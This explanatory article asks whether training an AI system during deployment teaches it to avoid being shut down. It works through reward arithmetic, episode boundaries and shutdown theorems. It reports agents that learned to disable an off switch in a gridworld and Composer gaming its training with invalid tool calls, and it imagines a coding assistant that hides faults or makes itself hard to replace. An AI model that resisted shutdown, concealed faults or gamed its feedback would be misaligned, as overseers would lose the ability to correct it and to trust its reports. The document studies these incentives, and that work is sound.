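# Continual learning in deployment and the link between an AI system's survival and its reward

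## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Continual learning is learning that continues after an AI system's release. It can change the system's weights (the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds), its memory, or other stored state. Most large language models do not learn through their weights after release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) illustrates the cycle their makers follow with an imagined coding assistant, CodeBot. The company trains CodeBot on a large body of code, freezes the weights, tests the result and releases it. For months users accept some of its suggestions and reject others, but none of this changes CodeBot. Eventually the company trains and releases a second version.

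Now suppose the company never freezes the weights. Each time users accept, reject or correct a suggestion, the weights shift a little, and this training on CodeBot's daily work continues until the company retires it. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, does something close to this with its model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into a training signal, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions and puts it into service.

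When the company switches off the two CodeBots, the frozen one loses no reward because it was earning none, while the learning one stops earning the reward it had received until then. An argument in AI safety starts from this difference and concludes that a system that learns during deployment is, in effect, trained to stay deployed, in a way that a system trained on separate tasks is not. The argument borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, and much of it depends on their exact meanings.

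### Reward, return and the weight update

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts, its surroundings respond, and the training process assigns a number, called the reward, to what the system did and uses it to adjust the system. The term does not imply that the system feels pleasure. A frozen model is no longer being adjusted, so it receives no reward in this sense, even when users praise it.

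The system's policy is the probability it gives each possible action in each situation. In a language model, the policy is determined by numbers called weights. A weight update changes the weights, usually slightly, making some actions more probable and others less.

Many actions pay off late, so a learning rule often looks past the next reward. It credits an action with the return, the sum of the rewards that follow, and it usually counts later rewards for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, sets how much less:

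G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 1 for each day of useful work, and γ is 0.9. If the company shuts it down after three days, the return from the first day is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it runs for five days, the return is about 4.10, and if it runs forever, the return is 10, because the shrinking terms add up to a finite sum. With γ at 0, the return is 1 in every case, since only the first day counts. Some real systems are trained this way. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day, as optimizing a single-step reward, so training scores each suggestion only on how that suggestion is received.

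An episode is a bounded stretch of activity, such as a game of chess or one programming exercise, after which the environment resets and the learning rule totals the return. The next episode begins the same way however the last one ended. A continuing task, such as controlling a chemical plant, has no built-in end. Theorists put both into one notation by treating the end of an episode as entry into a state that the system never leaves and that always yields zero reward, so a shutdown means zero reward at every later step.

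A task is continuing if its rewards go on without end, while learning is continual if the system keeps being updated. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning, and Behdin and colleagues note that such a problem can be episodic or unending. Composer never stops learning for long, but most of its tasks are short, and Cursor usually has the user's response within an hour. A factory controller with fixed settings has a task that never ends but learns nothing.

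The argument about survival concerns a system with both features. The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) recommend building such systems in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They contrast agents that keep adapting over one long stream of experience with today's chat models, which mostly aim at an outcome within the current exchange and carry little or nothing over to the next. Their examples include a health assistant that follows a user's sleep and activity for many months and may take steps that bring no benefit at first, or even do some harm, for the sake of a later gain. If someone turns that assistant off in the second month, it won't receive the rewards that would have come in the sixth.

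### The argument in four premises

1. Reward reaches the system only while it runs.
2. Staying on therefore raises the system's total reward.
3. The training updates are sensitive to that difference.
4. The updates strengthen behaviour that keeps the system on.

The conclusion is that training of this kind favours survival, and that training in closed episodes does not.

Premise 1 is that a system receives zero reward at every step after it is shut down, because it does nothing that could be scored. The premise also assumes that the designers attach no reward to the shutdown itself, although they could.

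The "therefore" in premise 2 also requires the rewards still to come to add up to more than zero. A learner that must keep a pole upright on a moving cart can earn +1 for every moment without a fall, so its return equals the length of time it lasts. But a robot in a maze may get −1 for every step until it finds the way out, so a longer run lowers its return. The assistant with its daily reward of 1 is like the pole-balancer.

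Premise 3 is about the learning rule rather than the rewards. It holds only if staying on changes the training updates, and a higher total reward over the system's working life is not enough to show that. Staying on may not change the updates if γ is 0, or if the company scores each exchange with a user separately. The researcher Joe Carlsmith calls the span over which an action's consequences can affect the training updates the "incentivized episode". Premise 3 amounts to a claim that this span extends past the point where a shutdown might occur.

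Premise 4 requires that some behaviour of the system affects how long it runs, that the system sometimes produces this behaviour, and that the update credits that behaviour rather than something that happened alongside it. The premise covers any such behaviour. CodeBot might last longer because its suggestions are good, because it writes code that no other assistant can maintain, or because it hides a fault that would have led the company to withdraw it.

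The last clause of the conclusion, about closed episodes, assumes that each episode starts afresh and that the return stops at the episode's boundary. The learning rule's return then doesn't include how many further episodes the system gets. The contrast holds only to the extent that these conditions are met in practice.

### What would survive

"Staying on" can mean several things for an AI system because a company can quickly separate the system's parts, whereas an animal's body, memory and lineage are hard to separate while it lives. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) studies this ambiguity experimentally. It defines a self-conception as a model's representation of what its "I" refers to, together with its judgments about whether that thing persists through given operations. It tests five self-conceptions, including the weights, the single instance and the whole model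 family. Under the family conception, the self ends only when no member of the lineage remains. Four candidates for what stays on matter for reward.

**A running process** is one copy of the model working on one job. It ends when the job finishes, the user closes the session or the machine stops, and it then receives no further reward. But the same weights may still be running in thousands of other processes that supply data for the same update, in which case ending one process hardly reduces the reward data available for training.

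A set of weights survives as a file until somebody deletes the last copy. Reward can stop well before that, because a company can withdraw a model from service and keep the file for years. On a stricter reading of survival, the weights end at every update, because the update overwrites the old numbers with new ones. Composer's weights would then last only hours, and the process that delivers the reward would also end them. The argument assumes the looser reading, in which the updated model is still the same system and continues to receive reward.

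**A store of memory** is text or other state that a system writes in one session and reads in later ones. It ends when someone deletes it. Deletion does not stop the reward, though an assistant without its notes may do worse work and receive less reward. The store can also outlast the weights, because a new model can read an old model's notes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sharply distinguishes memory from learning in the weights. It says that a model that recalls a user's name has only looked it up, and that a developer can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

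**A model line** is a series of versions in which each successor takes over the work of the one before. It ends when the company stops producing successors and retires the last version. Reward continues after a replacement, but it is now given for what the successor does. If the company made the successor by training the old weights further, the replacement is much like one large update. If it trained the successor from scratch, the old model's training has ended, and the successor's rewards will not change the old model.

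Whether an AI system survives an event can depend on what counts as the system. Suppose the company replaces CodeBot with a model trained from scratch and gives it CodeBot's notes. CodeBot's processes end and its weights go out of service, so neither receives any more reward. The memory and the line of models continue, and so does the reward for the work.

### Correlation, incentive and learned tendency

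"Training favours survival" can mean that survival and reward are correlated, that the system would gain by surviving, or that training has made it act so as to survive, and each claim needs different evidence.

A correlation between survival and reward means that systems that run longer collect more reward. This follows almost by arithmetic from premises 1 and 2. It holds even for a system that cannot influence when it stops running, such as one that runs until a date fixed in a contract. High reward can also explain long survival, as when a company keeps an assistant in service because users like its work.

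A system has an incentive to survive when it can take an action that would change how long it runs and raise the return that counts. This depends on the system's objective and circumstances, so the incentive can exist before the system has learned anything. The older worry about shutdown concerns incentives of this kind. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* describes the common concern that many objectives create an incentive for self-preservation, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". A coffee-fetching robot would have this incentive on a single errand, even with frozen weights, as long as it pursues the coffee and can foresee being switched off. The four premises instead concern the reward that adjusts the system while it works.

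An AI system has a learned tendency to survive if training has actually made behaviour that promotes its survival more likely. Two examples from the training of Cursor's Composer, neither related to shutdown, show how an incentive can become a learned tendency. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer therefore had an incentive to make an invalid call whenever it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer did learn to do this, and that Cursor stopped it by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. It edited less often until Cursor noticed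 and changed the reward.

An incentive can also fail to produce a tendency. If a system never tries the action that would prolong its run, the updates cannot strengthen that action.

An agent could also come to avoid shutdown even if its training never rewarded it for staying on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an argument for this by the researchers Krakovna and Kramár. Developers train an agent with one reward function, but the agent sees only part of the world during training, and many other reward functions would fit what it saw equally well. Krakovna and Kramár assume, roughly, that the agent is equally likely to end up with any of these. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, each function that would favour shutdown in a new situation then has an equally likely counterpart that favours staying active.

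*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a case in which an agent may avoid shutdown even though its incentive is to shut down. If the human ultimately wants the agent to shut down, steps towards shutdown have a high value, meaning that they are expected to lead to a high return. An agent that mistakes value for reward receives a proxy reward for each such step, and it may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them. Observing that a system avoids shutdown therefore does not establish that reward for staying on caused the behavior.

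## Does training in closed episodes really lack a link between survival and reward?

Training in closed episodes lacks a link between survival and reward only if the system's actions cannot change when an episode ends. Suppose an assistant earns 1 for each minute of useful work in a closed episode of at most sixty minutes. If the episode always ends at the sixtieth minute, no action changes how many minutes count, so the training updates cannot favour lasting longer. If a serious error also ends the episode, an assistant that makes one in the tenth minute collects 10, while a careful assistant collects 60. The updates will then favour whatever kept the careful assistant going.

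Real training environments often end episodes both at a time limit and on failure. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) describes the standard simulated environments in which researchers train walking robots. Runs last at most 1,000 steps, whatever the robot does, and in several of these environments a run also ends as soon as the robot falls, which it can do a lot to prevent.

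### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement learning researchers call the fall a termination and the time limit a truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software library that gives training environments a common interface, defines a termination by the state the agent has reached, usually one that means success or failure. A truncation occurs when time runs out, even though the episode could have continued.

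The two endings change what the learning rule assumes about the future. Many learning rules do not wait for the full return. After each step they take the reward r that has just arrived and add the estimated value V of the next state (the return expected from there on), a shortcut called bootstrapping. The credit for the step is then:

- r + γV(next state), after an ordinary step or a truncation
- r, after a termination, because no further reward can follow

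An endless run is worth 10 to the assistant that earns 1 a day with γ at 0.9. Suppose its run stops on a Friday. If the engineers record the stop as a termination, the learning rule assigns Friday's work a value of 1. If they record it as a truncation, the rule assigns it 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, as if the work had gone on forever. Only the termination lowers the value, by 9, although the assistant is idle on Saturday in both cases.

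Towers and colleagues illustrate the effect on behaviour with a car that must complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish is a termination, the car may cross the line heading for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash would happen. If the finish is a truncation, training pushes the car to drive as though the race continued, so it loses a little time but ends the last lap under control.

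*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of treating a time limit when training Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In one version, the limit of 300 steps was part of the task, and the robot could observe how much time remained. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining distance because the fall that followed no longer affected its reward. In the other version, the limit was only a cut-off, and training bootstrapped from the last state, adding an estimate of the reward that would have followed. This robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps, yet it could then hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.

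Neither robot learned to postpone the limit, because neither could move it. But the second learned to stay able to continue for 5,000 times the length of any training episode. Short episodes therefore do not guarantee a short horizon. If the learning rule treats the boundary as a truncation, closed episodes can teach a system to protect its ability to continue well past their end, even though the boundary carries no penalty and gives the system no reason to resist it.

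If the learning rule treats a time limit as a termination and the agent cannot tell how much time is left, the agent can learn to associate the ending with particular states. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps. In its data, that state leads to an ending once in every T steps. If the agent had always moved away at once, the data would show no endings from that state. The learning rule can therefore treat a fixed ending as a consequence of the agent's actions. Pardo and colleagues report that this confusion makes learning unstable and worsens performance. They do not describe agents that tried to put off the limit, and the true return gives agents no reason to do so. Still, a fixed ending fully removes the link between survival and reward only when the agent can tell how much time is left or the learning rule handles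 the limit correctly.

### Robots that learn not to fall

Designers often link survival to reward on purpose if the robot can influence when the episode ends. They add a small constant reward, called an alive bonus or survival bonus, for every step on which the robot is still upright. A fall ends the episode and therefore the bonus.

Reda and colleagues tested how large the survival bonus should be. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, ten times each, then scored all the walkers without the bonus so that the results were comparable. A bonus of 1 worked best by a clear margin. With no bonus, the walker fell forward and never found a proper gait, presumably because a robot that cannot yet walk loses little forward movement by falling. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance but never took a step, because the bonus was so large relative to the reward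 for walking that standing still was a good way to earn reward.

The same thing happened by accident in other experiments. When Reda and colleagues let the learner set target angles for the joints instead of forces, it could easily find one fixed set of angles that held the robot upright and earned the survival bonus. Pardo and colleagues saw a Hopper agent with no clock and a discount factor (γ) of 1 actively stay in place and collect the bonus.

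These results show that premise 4 of the argument, that updates strengthen behaviour that keeps the system on, can hold inside closed episodes. But the robots learned only to balance, in training where a run ended early if they lost balance. Nothing in the experiments suggests that they would also avoid a person reaching for their power switch, since their training included no such person.

### The sign of the reward

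An alive bonus is positive by design, but work on imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, shows that a link between survival and reward can also appear unintentionally and run in either direction. In one common method, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for moves that pass as the expert's. Two formulas for this reward are common, −log(1 − D) and log D, where D is the probability the discriminator assigns to a move being the expert's. Both rise as the agent's moves come to resemble the expert's, but the first is never negative and the second is never positive.

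*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the usual implementation of adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent is rewarded for behaving like an expert, does link reward to survival, because it gives zero reward for everything after an episode ends. If the reward formula is always positive, the agent earns more by staying in the episode, so it can gain by circling near the expert's path without ever finishing the task. A formula that is always negative has the opposite effect, since each step lowers the agent's total and it can gain by ending the episode early.

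The most telling test removed the demonstrations. It fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every move, so Hopper received the same positive reward at every step. This reward contained no information about hopping, and Hopper could collect more of it only by staying up longer. Hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent that had copied the expert's moves directly. But with the same positive reward formula, a simulated robot arm that had to touch a block as quickly as possible completely failed to reproduce what people had done, even with 600 human demonstrations.

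Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, worked out when circling pays. Suppose an ideal discriminator gives reward R for each expert move and 0 for any other, and the agent is one move away from finishing. If it finishes, it gets R and the episode ends. If it instead alternates a wrong move with a right one forever, it gets

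0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

The loop is worth at least R when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for any γ above about 0.618. At 0.5, the loop is worth two thirds of R, so finishing is better. At 0.99, a typical setting, the loop is worth nearly 50 times as much as finishing. The incentive to prolong an episode therefore depends heavily on the discount factor γ, even when the reward for each move is the same.

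Jena and colleagues then ran both formulas in small grid worlds. With the positive reward, agents failed to complete their tasks. The negative reward did well in worlds where reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode. In the simpler of these, the agent learned the task even with the discriminator fixed at 0.5, because the pressure to end the episode was enough. The negative reward failed in worlds where episodes could end in several ways, such as one with lava along the walls, where touching the lava also ends the episode. They call the positive reward's effect survival bias and the negative reward's effect termination bias.

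Something similar to termination bias appeared in a language model when Composer made invalid tool calls, which kept likely failures out of its training data. An assistant whose only feedback was complaints would also gain from ending its work early. The bias can even change direction during training. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that some reward formulas can give positive or negative rewards, but that early in training the discriminator easily spots an untrained agent and gives it mostly negative ones, so agents commonly learn to end their episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

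Kostrikov and colleagues dealt with the problem by dropping the assumption that an ending is worth zero. Their method learns a reward for the state after the end, so the agent can be rewarded for reaching an ending that the expert also reaches. Jena and colleagues object that this treats all endings alike, so an agent may fail to distinguish completing the task from failing it. They instead use a formula that gives both positive and negative rewards, so that the wrong move in each loop cancels what the right move earned. In both methods, the agent's incentive to reach or avoid an ending comes from the designers' choice of numbers, which they can adjust without giving up episodes.

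### An off switch inside an episode

An off switch differs from task hazards such as falls and lava because people use it to stop the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses a small simulated world to study how a learning agent responds to an off switch. It starts from the general point that if shutdown gives a return of zero, an agent can do better by preventing shutdown when it expects a positive return from continuing, or by causing it when it expects a negative one.

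In their off-switch world, an agent must cross a warehouse to a goal, in episodes of at most 100 steps. Each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 50. The direct path runs through a narrow corridor with an interruption tile. An agent that steps on the tile has a 50% chance of being frozen there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but the agent must take a longer route to press it. The designers wanted an agent that ignored the button, and they tracked this with a separate score hidden from the agent.

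Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms for 1 million steps each, with 20 runs per algorithm, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs to reduce noise. A2C learned to press the button. It is an on-policy learner, which means it learns the value of the behaviour it actually follows. The other algorithm, Rainbow, did not learn to press the button. Leike and colleagues had expected this because Rainbow is off-policy, meaning it learns the value of the best behaviour from data that other behaviour may have produced, and earlier theory had shown that off-policy learners can leave interruptions out of their estimates.

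Rainbow's result depended on a change that Leike and colleagues made to the algorithm. When the tile froze the agent, the agent might have chosen to go left while the environment made it push against a wall. The modified Rainbow learned from the imposed move. If it had learned from the move it chose, freezing would have lowered its estimate of the value of going left. A2C's result has a weakness too, because the button made a difference of only 4 points in the published plots.

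The interruption in this world is also a poor stand-in for a shutdown because it does not end the reward, and the frozen agent keeps losing a point at every step. Suppose the direct path takes 10 steps and the detour to the button makes it 20. On the direct path, the agent scores 40 when it gets through and −100 when it freezes, an average of −30. The detour scores 30, so pressing the button raises the average score by 60 points. Now suppose the interruption ended the episode on the fifth step, with no further penalties. The direct path would average 17.5, and pressing the button would add only 12.5 points. The agent would still have an incentive to disable the switch, because being stopped loses it the chance at the 50 points, but the incentive would be about a fifth as large. If there were also no prize at the goal, the agent would score highest by getting stopped as soon as possible.

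The experiment is an early result from small networks in a toy grid world of at most ten by ten cells. It does show that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn to disable an off switch in closed episodes, with no learning after release and no reward beyond the episode boundary. The agent only needs to encounter the switch during the episode and be able to affect it.

### Where an episode really ends

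All these links operate within a single episode. The claim that closed episodes are safe also requires that an agent gain nothing in training from later episodes. Designers may assume this because they have defined where an episode begins and ends. Carlsmith (2023) warns against this assumption in *Two concepts of an "episode"*.

Carlsmith's "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming unit of activity that designers pick out, such as a conversation with a user, and at the end of which they give reward. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time over which an action's consequences can affect the updates. Training can punish a model for neglecting consequences inside that span, but cannot directly punish it for neglecting later ones. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, because nothing that happens after 1 July can affect an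 update. It may be much shorter, depending on the algorithm.

As Carlsmith understands it, though he repeatedly urges caution, some common learning rules work only within the intuitive episode. They strengthen the actions that earned more reward within an episode, but not the earlier actions that led to a good episode. For example, CodeBot might hide a fault on Monday that would have led the company to withdraw it, and so get to work on Tuesday. If each day is an episode, Tuesday's reward strengthens what CodeBot did on Tuesday, but not Monday's concealment.

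Training can also optimise for results beyond what looks like a single episode. A designer might call predicting one token an episode, but the usual training of language models also adjusts the computation at that token according to how well it helps predict later ones. A company might train 1,000 agents to play StarCraft for 100 games each and keep only the agent that does best in the last game. Each game looks like an episode, but this selection favours agents that sacrifice early games to prepare for the last one. Carlsmith expects such outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than the training updates themselves. In small experiments with versions of the prisoner's dilemma, some supposedly short-sighted learners also acted to benefit later episodes. Companies also now give language-model agents tasks that can be long enough that a shutdown might well happen during what looks like a single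 episode.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that its concept of the incentivized episode is confused. Carlsmith introduces the incentivized episode as a span of time beyond which, by definition, training doesn't directly press the model to care. The commenter replied that this isn't true by definition of any span shorter than the whole of training. What happens within an episode causes the update, but the resulting behaviour can be concerned with more than that episode. For example, designers could reward a model during a ten-minute episode for whatever behaviour best indicates that it cares about the eleventh minute. Training would then push the model to care about the eleventh minute, even though nothing that happened in that minute affected an update. The commenter argued that calling this pressure indirect only means that people find it harder to see.

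The objection is right that training in closed episodes can push a system towards lasting beyond them. For example, if a reviewer scores CodeBot on ten-minute planning exercises and gives high marks to plans under which the customer will still depend on CodeBot next year, the updates will strengthen planning for CodeBot's own continuation, even though whether CodeBot actually continues never affects a mark. But it remains true that reward after the episode boundary cannot change the updates. This is a claim about which data enter the calculation, and an engineer can check it by altering what happens after the boundary and seeing whether the updates change.

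Carlsmith concedes much of this. He gives the example of a company that rewards a model in the short term for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit, and he grants that it's natural to say such training directly pressures the model towards a long-term goal. He keeps the narrower definition anyway, though he admits that it is hard to make precise and that the incentivized episode is harder to measure than the intuitive one. He also notes that a long-term goal can arise without such pressure. A model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute windows might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, because that goal can earn just as much reward within each window. A developer who wants to know whether closed-episode training favours survival therefore has to look at what the scoring rewards within the episode as well as where the episode ends.

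## How much reward does a shutdown cost an agent that would otherwise keep running?

If no episode boundary cuts off the return, an agent that is shut down loses the discounted sum of all the rewards it would have received afterwards. An agent that receives a reward of r at every step and never stops has a return of r / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If someone shuts it down right after the current step, it receives only the first r and loses γr / (1 − γ). With a reward of 1, the loss is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99.

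A deployed system more often faces a small chance of shutdown at every step than a certain shutdown at the next one, and some of its actions might change that chance.

### The value of continuing

Suppose that after each step there is a chance h that someone shuts the agent down for good, and that it earns nothing from then on. Let V be the return the agent can expect while it is still running. It earns r now, and with probability 1 − h it is in the same position one step later, which γ discounts once:

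V = r + γ(1 − h)V

Solving for V gives the value of continuing:

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − h))

A constant chance h of shutdown at each step works like extra discounting. An agent that earns reward r per step with discount factor γ has the same expected return as an agent that never stops and has discount factor γ(1 − h). For example, an agent that doesn't discount but has a 1% chance of shutdown at every step has an expected return of 100r, the same as an agent that runs forever with γ = 0.99.

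Suppose r is 1, h is 1%, and the agent can permanently remove the risk by accepting a one-time loss of reward. CodeBot might do this by neglecting its ordinary work for a while to make itself harder to replace. The most reward it could give up without a net loss is the difference between its expected return with and without the risk.

| How far ahead reward counts | With the risk | Without the risk | Gap |
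|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, no discounting | 9.6 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 100 steps, no discounting | 63.4 | 100 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 steps, no discounting | 100.0 | 1,000 | 900.0 |
| No end, γ = 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| No end, γ = 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 49.7 |
| No end, γ = 0.999 | 91.0 | 1,000 | 909.0 |

Premise 2, that staying on raises total reward, is true in every row, but in some rows the gain is small. If removing the risk of shutdown means giving up 20 units of reward, the agent ends up with less total reward when only 10 steps count and more when 100 do. It breaks even at about 71 steps or, if its run has no fixed end, at a discount factor γ of about 0.98.

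The gap grows quickly with the number of steps that count. While that number is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the gap, because a longer window contains more chances of a shutdown and more reward to lose after each one. With a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, about 91 runs in 100 still earn the full reward over 10 steps. An agent with that risk lasts 100 steps on average, so its expected reward levels off near 100, and from then on each further step that counts adds almost a full point to the gap.

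An agent with a short horizon can still lose much of its discounted reward from a shutdown that is close and likely. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, removing a 1% risk of shutdown at each step is worth 0.8, but preventing a certain shutdown after the current step is worth 9.

The effect of a shutdown depends on the length of a step as much as on the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37% of its undiscounted value. If a step is a single token, 100 steps make up a short paragraph, and a shutdown next week has practically no effect on the return. If a step is a working day, 100 steps take nearly five months, and the same shutdown could remove most of the return.

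### Why the sign of the reward matters

All of these figures assume a positive reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the case where it is negative. They studied AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that can learn any computable environment, and some close variants. No computer could run these agents, but their behaviour follows from their definitions.

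AIXI assigns a probability to each thing it might observe next, and these probabilities can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues proposed interpreting the shortfall as the probability that the agent observes nothing more, which they call death. If the probabilities add up to 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance of dying at this step, so h in the formula above is 0.01.

They then compared this kind of death with the inescapable zero-reward state that theorists use to mark the end of an episode. By their Theorem 5, any policy has the same value in both cases, because neither the missing probability nor a state with zero reward adds anything to the expected return. Engineers who don't specify a reward for shutdown have therefore, in effect, set it to 0, and this affects the agent's choices even if the agent has no explicit representation of death.

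Two further theorems concern a version of the agent that knows its true environment. An action that kills it at once has a value of exactly 0. In Theorem 7, rewards lie between 0 and 1. Martin and colleagues leave aside situations in which every action is worth 0, so some other action is always worth more than 0, and the agent never chooses the fatal one. In Theorem 8, all rewards are negative. Every action that keeps the agent alive is then worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Moving the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best.

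Reinforcement learning researchers usually treat the zero point of the reward scale as arbitrary. In a task that never ends, adding a constant k to every reward adds k / (1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. But if the agent can be shut down, it collects the constant only while it runs, so a positive constant adds more to the return of a policy that keeps the agent running longer, and a negative constant subtracts more.

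In the worked example with γ at 0.99, subtracting 2 from every reward turns the 1 per step into −1. The agent without the risk now has a return of −100 and the agent with the risk has about −50, so removing the risk lowers the return, and an immediate shutdown would be better still. Subtracting only 1 makes every reward 0, and the risk no longer matters. If the engineers also subtract 2 from the shutdown state, so that it gives a reward of −2 at every step forever, the agent without the risk does better again, with −100 against about −150, and the gap returns to 49.7. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would widen the gap without reversing it. Shifting the rewards while leaving the shutdown state unchanged can reverse it, and this kind of shift produced the survival bias and termination bias in imitation learning.

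Many systems receive both positive and negative rewards. Suppose CodeBot gets +1 for each suggestion that users accept and −1 for each one they reject. If users accept 60%, it earns 0.2 per suggestion on average. With γ at 0.99, removing the 1% risk of shutdown then raises its expected return by about 10, so it would no longer give up 20 in reward to do so. If users accept only 45%, it loses 0.1 per suggestion and would have a higher return if the company shut it down. CodeBot can move between these cases under the same reward rule as the quality of its work or the patience of its users changes.

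Theorem 7 excludes only actions that end the run immediately, with certainty and with no reward. Suppose that γ is 0.9, and that an agent can either finish a job that gives a reward of 1 and ends its run, or continue with work that gives 0.05 at every step. Continuing has a discounted value of 0.5, so an optimal agent finishes the job, even though all its rewards are positive. Whether an optimal agent keeps running depends on whether continuing yields more discounted reward than the best way of ending the run. The theorems also assume that the agent knows how its actions affect its survival. Martin and colleagues show separately that an agent that has to learn this can become too confident of surviving.

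*Revisiting the shutdown problem* presents a theorem by Elliott Thornley that reaches a similar either-or result without using rewards. An agent can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several ordinary ways, and that it cares only about the consequences of its actions, so it doesn't object to meddling with the button in itself. Under these conditions, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and presses the button if it prefers what would happen with it pressed.

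In this model, an agent loses no reward by interfering with its shutdown, so even the slightest preference for continuing is enough to make it interfere. The agent that counts 10 steps of reward would gain only 0.4 by removing its shutdown risk, yet under Thornley's assumptions it would remove it. If doing so reduced its reward by even 1, it would leave the risk alone. How often a real system's small stake in continuing would change its behavior therefore depends heavily on how much it must give up to influence its own shutdown.

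### Average reward over an unlimited future

The table shows the gap growing as γ approaches 1. Some researchers want continual learners to drop discounting altogether. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a continual learning agent should maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, within a limit on how much computation it may use at each step. They argue that this suits an agent with a long life because it favours building up skills that pay off late. The objective is:

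average reward = the limit, as T grows without end, of (expected total reward over T steps) / T

If the running average keeps swinging and never settles, they take the lowest value that it keeps returning to.

For example, if the agent with a reward of 1 and a 1% risk gives up a one-off amount of reward c to remove the risk, its average over T steps is (T − c) / T, or 1 − c/T, which approaches 1 as T grows. If it keeps the risk, its expected total never exceeds 100, so its expected average is at most 100/T, which approaches 0. Removing the risk is therefore better for any finite c. If c is one million, the agent that removed the risk has a lower expected total until roughly step 1,000,100 and a higher one at every later step, and an unlimited future always includes those later steps.

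Even a small chance of permanent safety would justify the sacrifice. If the sacrifice works only one time in a thousand, the average reward is 0.001, which is still more than 0.

Kumar and colleagues discuss the property behind this result, though not in connection with shutdown. They imagine two agents that are identical except that one repeats a single action for its first 10,000 steps and does very badly. Both have the same average reward, because no finite stretch can change the long-run average. They regard this as a limitation of the objective.

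The same property means that, taken literally, the objective gives the agent no reason to give up any reward to reduce its risk of shutdown if it cannot remove the risk completely. If the agent cuts its chance of shutdown from 1% per step to one in a million, its expected total reward rises from 100 to a million, but the average over infinitely many steps is 0 in both cases. No real system can bring its risk of ending to exactly zero for all time, so the conclusion that an agent would accept any finite loss to avoid shutdown describes a limiting case.

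Blackwell optimality, a stricter criterion, removes the oddity by requiring a policy to be optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. As γ approaches 1, the value of continuing approaches 100 with the 1% risk and a million with the smaller one, so an agent meeting this criterion would give up nearly a million in reward for the reduction. Kumar and colleagues mention the criterion as a possible supplement but suspect that continual learners may seldom need it, since an agent that must keep learning earns a lower average reward if it learns slowly.

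Their definition of an agent also affects what counts as a shutdown. One of their examples is an agent that predicts electricity prices. At the end of each month, it trains a new neural network from scratch on the past year's data to replace the old one. The agent is the whole system, including the training procedure, so its average reward includes what it receives after each replacement. Maximising that average gives it no reason to preserve any particular network, and may give it a reason to replace one that predicts badly. Its reward would fall permanently to zero only if the company stopped the monthly cycle.

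Average reward is also primarily a measure for designers, and an agent judged by it may not be trained to maximise it. Kumar and colleagues expect that nobody could maximise it exactly, even in simple environments, and they note that discounted reward has received more attention in the field. An engineer who wants high average reward may still train the network with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

### When nobody knows what the agent wants

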